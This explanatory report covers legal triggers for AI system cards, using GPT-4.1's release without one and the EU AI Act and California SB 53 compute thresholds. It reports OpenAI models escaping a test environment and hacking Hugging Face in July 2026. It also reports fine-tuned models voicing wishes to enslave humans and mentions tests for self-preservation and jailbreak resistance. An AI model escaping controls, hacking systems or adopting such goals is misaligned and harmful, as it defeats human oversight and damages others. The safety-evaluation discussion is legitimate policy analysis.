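# Which AI models should need a system card by law: compute thresholds, capability tests and "not frontier" claims

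## GPT-4.1: a release without a system card

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with an AI model. It describes how the developer tested the model, what risks it found and what safeguards are in place. Some companies call it a model card or a safety report. Large AI developers began publishing these reports voluntarily. Laws in the European Union and several US states now require similar documents, but only for models above a certain threshold, and legislators, companies and researchers disagree about where to set it.

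On 14 April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. OpenAI said the model was not "frontier" and so needed no report, according to AI News' *Tests Suggest OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Is Less Aligned Than GPT-4o*. No law required one at the time, but OpenAI had published safety reports for similar earlier models, as CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* pointed out. The dispute is a good place to start because GPT-4.1 was an ordinary product upgrade, and such releases are harder to decide on than record-breaking new models, which almost everyone agrees a developer should report on.

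### What a card contains and what can trigger one

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives an idea of what system cards usually contain. It has sections on training data, requests the model should refuse, conversations about mental health, health questions, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) and prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads).

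System cards are useful largely because they let customers compare models before switching. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* covers a model released in February 2025. It reports that, on prompts combining text and images, GPT-4.5 avoided unsafe answers as reliably as the older GPT-4o, with both scoring 0.99 out of 1. But GPT-4.5 was worse at accepting harmless requests, scoring 0.31, against 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.96 for o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers.

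Any rule that requires system cards needs a trigger, a condition that determines which models must have one. A compute trigger is based on the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, used to train a model. The EU's law sets a threshold at 10^25 FLOPs, and California's sets one at 10^26. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 317 years to reach 10^25, while ten thousand such chips running nonstop would take just under twelve days.

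A capability trigger depends on what tests show the model can do, such as how much it would help a novice make a biological weapon. A company trigger depends on the developer rather than the model, and usually uses the developer's revenue or research spending. Lawmakers can combine these triggers, as California's did.

The meaning of "frontier" varies. Loosely, a frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. In California's law, it is a foundation model (a general-purpose model that people can build many products on) trained with more than 10^26 operations. That law did not exist in April 2025, so OpenAI must have meant something else.

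### What OpenAI disclosed about the model

The main public document at launch was OpenAI's product announcement, *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API*. It covered GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini and nano, which were available only through the API, the interface software developers use to build models into their own products. OpenAI wrote that the new models outperformed GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini "across the board". They could take in up to a million tokens (word fragments) at once, compared with 128,000 for GPT-4o, and GPT-4.1 cost 26% less than GPT-4o for a typical query.

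The biggest gains were in coding and in following instructions. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model receives a body of code and a description of a fault and must write the repair, GPT-4.1 completed 54.6% of tasks and GPT-4o 33.2%. On MultiChallenge, which tests whether a model keeps to instructions over a long conversation, GPT-4.1 gained 10.5 percentage points. A selection from the announcement's results, all in per cent, shows how the model stood against the rest of OpenAI's range:

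| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 54.6 | 33.2 | 38.0 | 41.0 | 49.3 |
| Aider polyglot, diff format (code editing) | 52.9 | 18.2 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 60.4 |
| MultiChallenge (instructions) | 38.3 | 27.8 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 39.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 66.3 | 46.0 | 69.5 | 75.7 | 77.2 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 48.1 | 13.1 | 36.7 | 74.3 | 87.3 |

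Whether GPT-4.1 was a frontier model depends on how much weight each benchmark gets, and nobody had agreed on the weights. It trailed the reasoning models by a wide margin in science and mathematics, but it beat every other OpenAI model in the table at software repair, and OpenAI advertised it as "a leading model for coding". The table leaves out other companies' models, so it doesn't show where GPT-4.1 stood in the industry. The announcement also gave no figure for training compute, so an outsider could not have applied a compute threshold either.

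In the GPT-4.1 announcement, OpenAI said it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from the API on 14 July 2025, because GPT-4.1 offered "improved or similar performance on many key capabilities" at much lower cost. GPT-4.5 had a system card, so developers who made the switch would be moving to a model with less safety documentation.

### Whether it needed a card

The case for omitting the system card is stronger than the critics allowed. GPT-4.1 added no new kind of input or output, such as speech. If a stronger model has already been tested for dangerous capabilities and fell below the danger level, a weaker one very probably will too. Repeating the tests takes staff time that could go to the models most likely to be dangerous.

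OpenAI's own policy follows this logic. When CyberScoop asked about the missing report, a spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rulebook for severe risks, in a version dated 15 April, the day after the release. The framework uses a capability trigger that OpenAI wrote and applies itself. It covers any deployment with a "plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks an existing safeguards report does not address. The thresholds concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework covers incremental updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability, and OpenAI promises to publish results only for "major deployments".

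The argument works for the risks that the framework tracks, but a card also covers whether a model refuses what it should, resists jailbreaks and keeps to the limits a business sets. Those behaviors depend on the details of training, and they can get worse from one model to the next while capability stays level or improves. A test of o1 is therefore weak evidence of how GPT-4.1 will behave in a bank's customer-service chatbot.

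GPT-4.1's expected wide use strengthens the point. Dominik Jurinčić, a data scientist at the security-testing company SplxAI, told CyberScoop that he expected many businesses to upgrade because OpenAI marketed GPT-4.1 as a successor to its most popular model for companies. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, complained more narrowly that OpenAI had not been clear about backing off an earlier commitment to test fine-tuned models (finished models that have had further training on extra data). He accepted that people can disagree about whether such models need testing at all.

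### What the later tests found

The API-only release lasted a month, so any reassurance it offered was brief. In May 2025 OpenAI put GPT-4.1 into ChatGPT for paying subscribers and replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 mini for all users, including free users, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT*. Michelle Pokrass, who led post-training research at OpenAI, said the company had planned to keep the model in the API but changed its plan because users asked for it.

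That month OpenAI also opened a web page of safety scores. As Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* described it, the page covers invented facts, harmful content, obedience to instructions and resistance to jailbreaks. VentureBeat listed the scores for GPT-4.1, where 1 is the best possible:

- 0.99 for avoiding unsafe answers on standard prompts, and 0.86 on harder ones
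- 0.96 against jailbreaks written by people
- 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic collection of known jailbreak techniques
- 0.71 for obeying the system's instructions when a user's message conflicts with them
- 0.40 and 0.63 on two tests of factual accuracy, SimpleQA and PersonQA

eWeek reported that OpenAI's models scored between 0.23 and 0.85 on StrongReject, with GPT-4.1 the lowest. It scored below GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that GPT-4.1 beat on nearly every measure of ability. OpenAI's method counts only the most effective tenth of the attacks on each prompt, so the score is close to a worst case, but a developer choosing a model in April would still have wanted to see it. The scores also didn't amount to a system card, because they included no tests for biological or cyber capability and no explanation of why OpenAI judged the model fit for release.

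Outsiders had begun their own tests by then. SplxAI set up GPT-4.1 as a financial-advice chatbot with 11 security directives, using the same prompts it had used on GPT-4o. In more than 1,000 simulated cases, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse. Adding OpenAI's recommended wording to the old prompt did not help, and in some cases made the results worse. A prompt written from scratch did better, but took four to five hours of work.

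SplxAI sells this sort of testing. Reusing an old prompt also puts a new model at a disadvantage, but most businesses would do the same. The result has a plausible explanation too. OpenAI warned that GPT-4.1 could be "more literal" than its predecessors, and a model that does exactly what its instructions say needs every prohibition spelled out. As Jurinčić put it, explaining "everything else" explicitly is very hard. If this explanation is right, the model's literalness caused both the improvement that OpenAI advertised and the weakness that SplxAI measured.

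A second set of tests concerned alignment, the degree to which a model behaves as its makers intend. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security hole. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers, such as claims that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Training on secure code had no such effect, nor did training on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it. After the insecure-code training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time.

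*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a similar experiment on four families of models, with eight questions and thirty answers to each. Alignment fell after insecure-code training in GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Other models therefore share the weakness, though Betley and colleagues found it much stronger in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o. These experiments do not show that GPT-4.1 was misaligned when OpenAI released it, and a system card from 2025 would probably not have included such a test. But OpenAI sold fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 as a service, and its framework lists "enabling finetuning" as a change that can make an old safety assessment out of date.

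The most direct evidence on the released models came later in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's systems. Anthropic tested for flattery of the user, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, among other things. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, it found OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini in line with its own models, and raised concerns about possible misuse of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. A competitor's findings deserve some caution, but the more capable reasoning models did better in these tests. A rule requiring reports only on the most capable models would therefore have missed the two models whose possible misuse concerned Anthropic.

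### Where the exemption came from

The "not frontier" exemption OpenAI used in 2025 was already in the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. The spokesperson who answered CyberScoop also cited these commitments, and OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces them in full. Under the sixth commitment, companies publish reports on "all new significant model public releases within scope", with safety evaluations, limitations and the results of adversarial testing. But the scope clause at the top says that where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It lists GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 among the models that a new one must surpass.

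The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023), a think tank, pointed out within days that a system only as capable as GPT-4 would be out of scope. The word "current" can widen this gap, depending on which date it refers to. If it means July 2023, almost every major model since then is in scope, including GPT-4.1. If it means the day of each release, which is how OpenAI seems to have read it, a company has to publish a report only when it takes the overall lead, so a developer that is always in second place never has to publish one.

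Later texts used different comparisons. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), in the September version for a second group of companies, compares a model with its own developer's most advanced model. This would cover the best model from a developer that trails its competitors, but OpenAI could still exclude GPT-4.1 by pointing to o1. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which companies agreed to that May, defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Since matching is enough, a model that its maker calls a leader in coding might qualify, but the definition does not say which capabilities count.

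OpenAI had at times described its practice more broadly. In a statement for the UK's AI safety summit in 2023, it said that it evaluated "each new major model" for safety. OpenAI's *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025) reaffirmed the earlier promises two months before GPT-4.1 came out. A reader of those statements could fairly have expected a system card, but the July 2023 scope clause gave no grounds for expecting one.

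A company can delay a model card without claiming that its model is not "frontier", as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google could hardly have made that claim, because it called the model its most capable yet when it released it to the public on 25 March 2025, as Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card in apparent violation* (2025) reported. Google's head of product for Gemini instead said that the release was "experimental", according to a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. Google published the card on 16 April, 22 days after the public got access. The card did not mention outside testing until Google revised it on 28 April, and the revised version did not name the testers, according to PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, which had no legal force, accusing the company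 of breaking its Seoul promises, as Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reported.

By 2026 OpenAI had chosen to publish a card for GPT-5.5 Instant and, in its *AI policy window*, to call for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" in the United States. OpenAI also made the decisions about GPT-4.1. It decided what "frontier" meant, picked the benchmarks the public could see and concluded that it owed no report. Where its framework leaves doubt about whether a model is covered, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, makes the final decision. The White House commitments name no outside body to rule on scope, and the Seoul text calls only for companies to explain how outsiders are involved in checking their adherence, "if at all". Anyone who thought OpenAI had misclassified GPT-4.1 could complain in public or run their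 own tests after the release, as SplxAI did.

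## The EU rule: a presumption at 10^25 operations

In the European Union, a developer that thinks its model is not at the frontier has to convince a regulator. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts the most capable models in a separate category, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". General-purpose models can do many tasks, and other companies can build them into their products. Systemic risks are specific to the most capable of these models and could significantly affect the EU market, for instance by harming public health or security. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces the rules through its AI Office and decides disputed cases.

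### How a model enters the category

A model belongs in the category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Because matching is enough, a developer cannot avoid the rule by being in second place, as it could under the White House wording of July 2023. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Lawmakers kept that figure when they amended the Act in July 2026, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

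The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets these articles. They do not bind companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to rise as models improve, but the 10^25 figure does not rise automatically. The Commission can change it by delegated act, which is secondary legislation that it adopts itself.

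A developer, which the Act calls a "provider", must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate how much a model will use before the main training run starts. They may therefore have to give notice before the model has been trained.

The provider can contest the presumption in the same notice. It bears the burden of proving that the model does not match the most advanced ones, using benchmark results, or forecasts if training is unfinished. The Commission takes into account how far the model exceeds the threshold. A model with high-impact capabilities stays in the category even if it has good safeguards, such as filters. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end, but the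 provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

If GPT-4.1 had taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train, OpenAI could have pointed to its mathematics scores, and the Commission to its software repair scores. The Act has no rule for weighing these against each other either, so the result would still be a judgment call. But the Commission would make it instead of OpenAI, and would have to give OpenAI its reasons.

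The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists the number of users, scalability and access to tools among the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, have proposed making the number of users a key indicator, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. That would help the Commission designate small but widely used models like GPT-4.1 mini.

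Designation works only if the Commission notices the model. The Commission reads the duty to notify as depending on compute until it adopts other benchmarks. Under that reading, a developer whose model matches the best ones on less than 10^25 FLOP does not have to notify the Commission.

### Counting the operations

A rule of thumb for language models is that training compute equals about 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each token, every parameter takes part in roughly two operations when the model makes a prediction, and four more when the training process works out how to correct it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

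6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is almost four times the EU's threshold but well below California's 10^26, so the model is presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU and is not a frontier model in California.

The legal total can be higher than the formula suggests, because the European Commission counts all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. That includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. The Commission does not count safety testing, failed experiments or the training of reward models, which score a model's answers during training.

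The most important exclusion is probably for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The compute used to train the larger model does not count toward the smaller one's total. A developer could spend 10^26 FLOP on a large model, transfer much of its ability to a small one and release only the small one, with a total below 10^25. The developer would have to count the operations the large model used to generate private training data, but that number will often be much smaller. Counting the large model's training would create the opposite problem, since even a tiny model made for phones could then fall into the category.

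Providers make these estimates themselves, by any method they judge accurate to within 30%. A model with a reported total of 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold. These estimates are difficult to check. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the JRC, discusses how a regulator might verify both the training runs that companies declare and those they do not. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 three civil society groups complained in an open letter that the Act's most demanding duties rest on self-declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

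### New versions and outside modifiers

The guidelines leave little room for a company to exempt its own updates as "not frontier". The European Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pre-training run, which builds its general abilities. Everything the provider later develops from that run is legally the same model. GPT-4.1 would therefore be in the category if it came from the same run as an earlier model in the category, but OpenAI would have to count the compute separately if it came from a new run. A model can also start below the threshold and cross it through later training, so providers have to keep counting compute after release.

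This approach falls short for anyone who wants a card with each release, because the provider does not have to write a separate report for every version. It must instead keep one set of documentation up to date and assess risks continuously, with more thorough assessments at intervals and before key decisions.

The Commission is more lenient when another company modifies the model. That company normally becomes a provider, with duties of its own, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train on another 5.2 trillion tokens. If the original developer does not disclose its training compute and the modifier cannot estimate it, the limit for a systemic-risk model becomes a third of the legal threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently be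 this large.

A relative limit makes some sense, because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. But compute is a poor measure of how much a model's behavior changes. Betley and colleagues misaligned GPT-4o by training it on insecure code, which took far less than a third of the original compute. When customers fine-tune a model through the developer's service, the developer may still be responsible, since the Commission considers who controls the model's weights (its trained parameters).

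### What crossing the threshold triggers

Many of the Act's documentation duties begin far below 10^25. The Commission generally regards a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The main duties in Articles 53 and 55 are as follows:

| Duty | Models covered | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including test results | All general-purpose models, with an open-source exemption | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
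| Information on capabilities and limitations | All general-purpose models, with an open-source exemption | Companies that build on the model |
| Summary of training content | All general-purpose models | The public |
| Evaluations, including adversarial testing, and work to assess and reduce systemic risks | Systemic-risk models only | No duty to publish |
| Reports of serious incidents | Systemic-risk models only | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
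| Cybersecurity for the model and its hardware | Systemic-risk models only | No duty to publish |

Open-source models lose their exemption if they enter the systemic-risk category. A company whose model crosses 10^25 operations must test it and answer to a regulator, but the Act does not require the company to publish a system card. The only document that Articles 53 and 55 require it to publish is a summary of the training content, which every provider of a general-purpose model must publish anyway. The Commission must keep what it obtains under these articles confidential.

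Companies can use a Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signing is optional, so the Code cannot make a public card compulsory for everyone. A company that does not sign must show that it complies by other means, such as by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and may face more requests for information. Formal technical standards would carry more legal weight, but the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date.

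A bank moving its chatbot from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 would care most about the information that providers must give to companies building on their models. Providers have this duty whether or not a model reaches the 10^25 threshold. In its published answers on the guidelines, the European Commission describes this information as covering intended tasks, technical specifications, integration and training data, but does not mention test results. The bank might therefore still not have learned of GPT-4.1's poor jailbreak score.

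The duties also apply only to models on the EU market. Offering a model through an API counts as placing it on the market, so GPT-4.1's API-only launch would not have exempted it. Internal use counts if it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights, but a company's use of a model only for its own research generally does not. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It was unclear whether the Act covered the incident because it generally exempts testing before release, according to New York Times reporting summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

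### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models on the market before August 2025, such as GPT-4.1, have until August 2027 to comply.

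The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about Article 55. This suggests that the Office already had a working list of such providers. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade-secret protection.

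Uuk reported that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. It wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The AI Office's AI safety unit has only about 40 people, so it would struggle to examine many models closely.

### Pressure to change the threshold

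That workload may grow quickly. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months. EU governments and experts had urged the Commission to update the figure, but it had not committed to doing so. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms.

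Whether to raise the threshold depends on its purpose. If it is meant to cover the most advanced current models, as Article 3(64) implies, a fixed threshold will cover more and more ordinary models as companies spend more on training. Raising it to 10^26 would exclude Llama 3.1 405B, for example. If the aim is to cover models that can do serious harm, there is a case for lowering it, because better training methods produce the same abilities with fewer operations. Under that aim, a competitor's release of a stronger model is also not a reason to raise the threshold, because it doesn't make existing models safer.

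Erben and colleagues proposed regular reviews of the threshold, with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. An internal Commission note lists a review of the threshold as a priority for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note lists work on the criteria for systemic risk as a low priority, although clearer criteria would help the Commission find dangerous models that a compute threshold misses.

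## California's rule: 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue

Unlike the EU, California requires a public report. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the developer of a covered model to publish a transparency report by the day it releases the model. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) allows a system card to serve as this report if it contains the required information. But the law covers only models above 10^26 operations, and it requires risk information only from companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

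### What each test decides

A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is not a "frontier model" under California law, so its developer has no duty to report, whatever the model can do. Unlike the European Commission, the state has no power to designate a model below the threshold.

The revenue test decides how much the report must contain. A "large frontier developer" is one that had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates (companies that control it, that it controls or that share an owner with it). The duties divide as follows:

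| Duty | Smaller frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use | Yes | Yes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | No | Yes |
| Publish how far outside evaluators were involved | No | Yes |
| Publish other steps taken under the company's safety framework | No | Yes |
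| Write, publish and follow a safety framework, and review it yearly | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | Yes | Yes |

A smaller developer's report therefore needs no test results, and most product pages already contain much of the required information. A large developer's report is closer to a system card, but only for catastrophic risks. These are foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. A bank choosing a chatbot would still have no right to see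 a jailbreak score like GPT-4.1's. Developers may also redact trade secrets, but they must describe what they removed and why.

Under the law, whether GPT-4.1 needed a system card would have depended on whether it took more than 10^26 operations, rather than on OpenAI's own idea of "frontier". Releasing the model only through the API would not have exempted it, since the law counts any release to third parties for use. The law also has no exemption for "experimental" releases like Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It exempts access only if the main purpose of the access is to develop or evaluate the model, which would be hard to argue for a release to the general public. If Gemini 2.5 Pro took more than 10^26 operations, its card would have been late, because Google published it 22 days after release.

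### Updates to an existing model

SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) and other material modifications. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 9.5 × 10^25, so the developer can release the model without a report. If it then uses another 10^25 operations on an update, the total reaches 1.05 × 10^26, and the updated model needs a report even though the update accounts for less than a tenth of the compute.

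Developers therefore can't avoid the law by splitting training into stages. They might avoid it through distillation, because the definition doesn't mention distillation or synthetic data. Companies that fine-tune someone else's frontier model also seem to be exempt, since a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the 10^26 test. The EU has a stricter rule for companies that modify another developer's model.

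Once a model passes the compute threshold, its developer must publish another report for each "substantially modified version". For readers who want a card with each release, this is better than the EU's single set of documentation. But SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a change qualifies, while smaller ones need not publish any criterion.

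A company that can no longer call an update "not frontier" can therefore call it "not substantially modified". But it has less freedom than OpenAI had in 2025, because a large developer must publish its criterion, follow it, and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days. The law also bans materially false statements about compliance, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million, less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company in the upper tier.

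### How legislators drew the line

The 10^26 figure comes from President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more compute than that. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California legislators had already used the number in SB 1047, a broader AI safety bill that combined it with a minimum training cost of $100 million. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. In his veto message, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 53, he wrote that any framework for regulating AI "needs to keep pace with the technology itself".

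Newsom then convened a group of experts, who published their recommendations in June 2025. The next month Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, expanded SB 53 into a transparency law for the largest AI companies, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The committee's September analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the concessions that legislators made to the bill's opponents after that. Several of them concern who and what the law covers:

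- They raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million.
- They removed foundation models below the compute threshold.
- They took away the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation.
- They limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. Under the higher revenue test, a company with $300 million in revenue and a model above 10^26 operations publishes only the basic report. The legislature wrote in the law's findings that it wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier". It also conceded that these companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future, which could require another law.

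The loss of the Attorney General's power may matter more in the long run. The state's Department of Technology must instead recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and the legislature decides whether to act. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* sets a deadline of 1 January 2027 for the first recommendations. Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California bills usually take effect the following January, unless they pass by a two-thirds vote as urgent measures or the state finds another shortcut. A new figure that the legislature adopts in 2027 would therefore normally apply from 2028.

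The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the department has to consider: whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, whether the definitions are simple to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Developers can usually predict their compute because they plan their training runs, but it is hard for outsiders to verify because most companies keep their totals secret. Revenue is easier to check, at least for companies that publish accounts.

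Other states have followed California. New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to bring it close to SB 53, including the $500 million revenue test, and Illinois enacted SB 315. All three states' laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Ziosi (2026) says in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 inspired the other two, so they may share any weakness in California's definitions. In Congress, the draft Great American AI Act would create a federal version. So would a revised FRONTIER Act, which would set a minimum federal standard, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *Policy can still work on short timelines*.

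### Capable models below 10^26

The best evidence that the line misses important models came on 4 December 2026 from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them considerably less. These included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. SB 53 would not require a transparency report for any model below the line, although its findings call for legislation "to track the frontier of artificial intelligence research".

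McCandlish attributes many recent gains to better algorithms as well as more compute. He expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. If he is right, the gap between the legal definition of a frontier model and what most people mean by the term will widen.

In 2025 Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger. Simon Willison reproduced the statement on his blog. The disclosure shows that more than a year later, most of Anthropic's new models were still below the 10^26 threshold.

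McCandlish did not give a total for each model, so outsiders cannot tell which ones the law covers. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports his clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so the count does not leave out this later stage of training. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that McCandlish said only "most", so Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could be above 10^26. Nesov guessed that several versions of Opus were below it. If both are true, SB 53 would cover Anthropic's best models but miss the ones just behind them.

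The claim covers only one company, and nobody outside Anthropic can check it. It also makes Anthropic look good, since the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors. But McCandlish used the claim to argue for regulation that would reach more of Anthropic's own models, and he accepted that publishing it put the company at a competitive disadvantage. That makes it more credible than a similar claim from a company asking for an exemption. Anthropic publishes system cards voluntarily, so the public has not lost much information yet, but the company could stop publishing them for any model below the threshold, just as OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one.

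### The Hugging Face incident

McCandlish also blamed the 10^26-operation threshold for a gap in incident reporting. SB 53 did not apply when OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The state said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

Compute could explain this, because the law requires incident reports only for frontier models and encourages them for other foundation models. If OpenAI's models took 10^26 operations or fewer to train, the company had no duty to report incidents involving them to the state.

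But the law's definition of a "critical safety incident" could have excluded the hack regardless of the amount of compute. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without causing harm, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. A break-in that injured nobody and did limited damage would probably meet none of these conditions. So lowering the compute threshold might not have made the incident reportable unless legislators also reversed their September 2025 decision to require actual harm.

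According to Pho, Wiener said Newsom should have accepted his original bill, SB 1047. That bill had the same 10^26-operation threshold, so it could have helped only if compute was not the obstacle.

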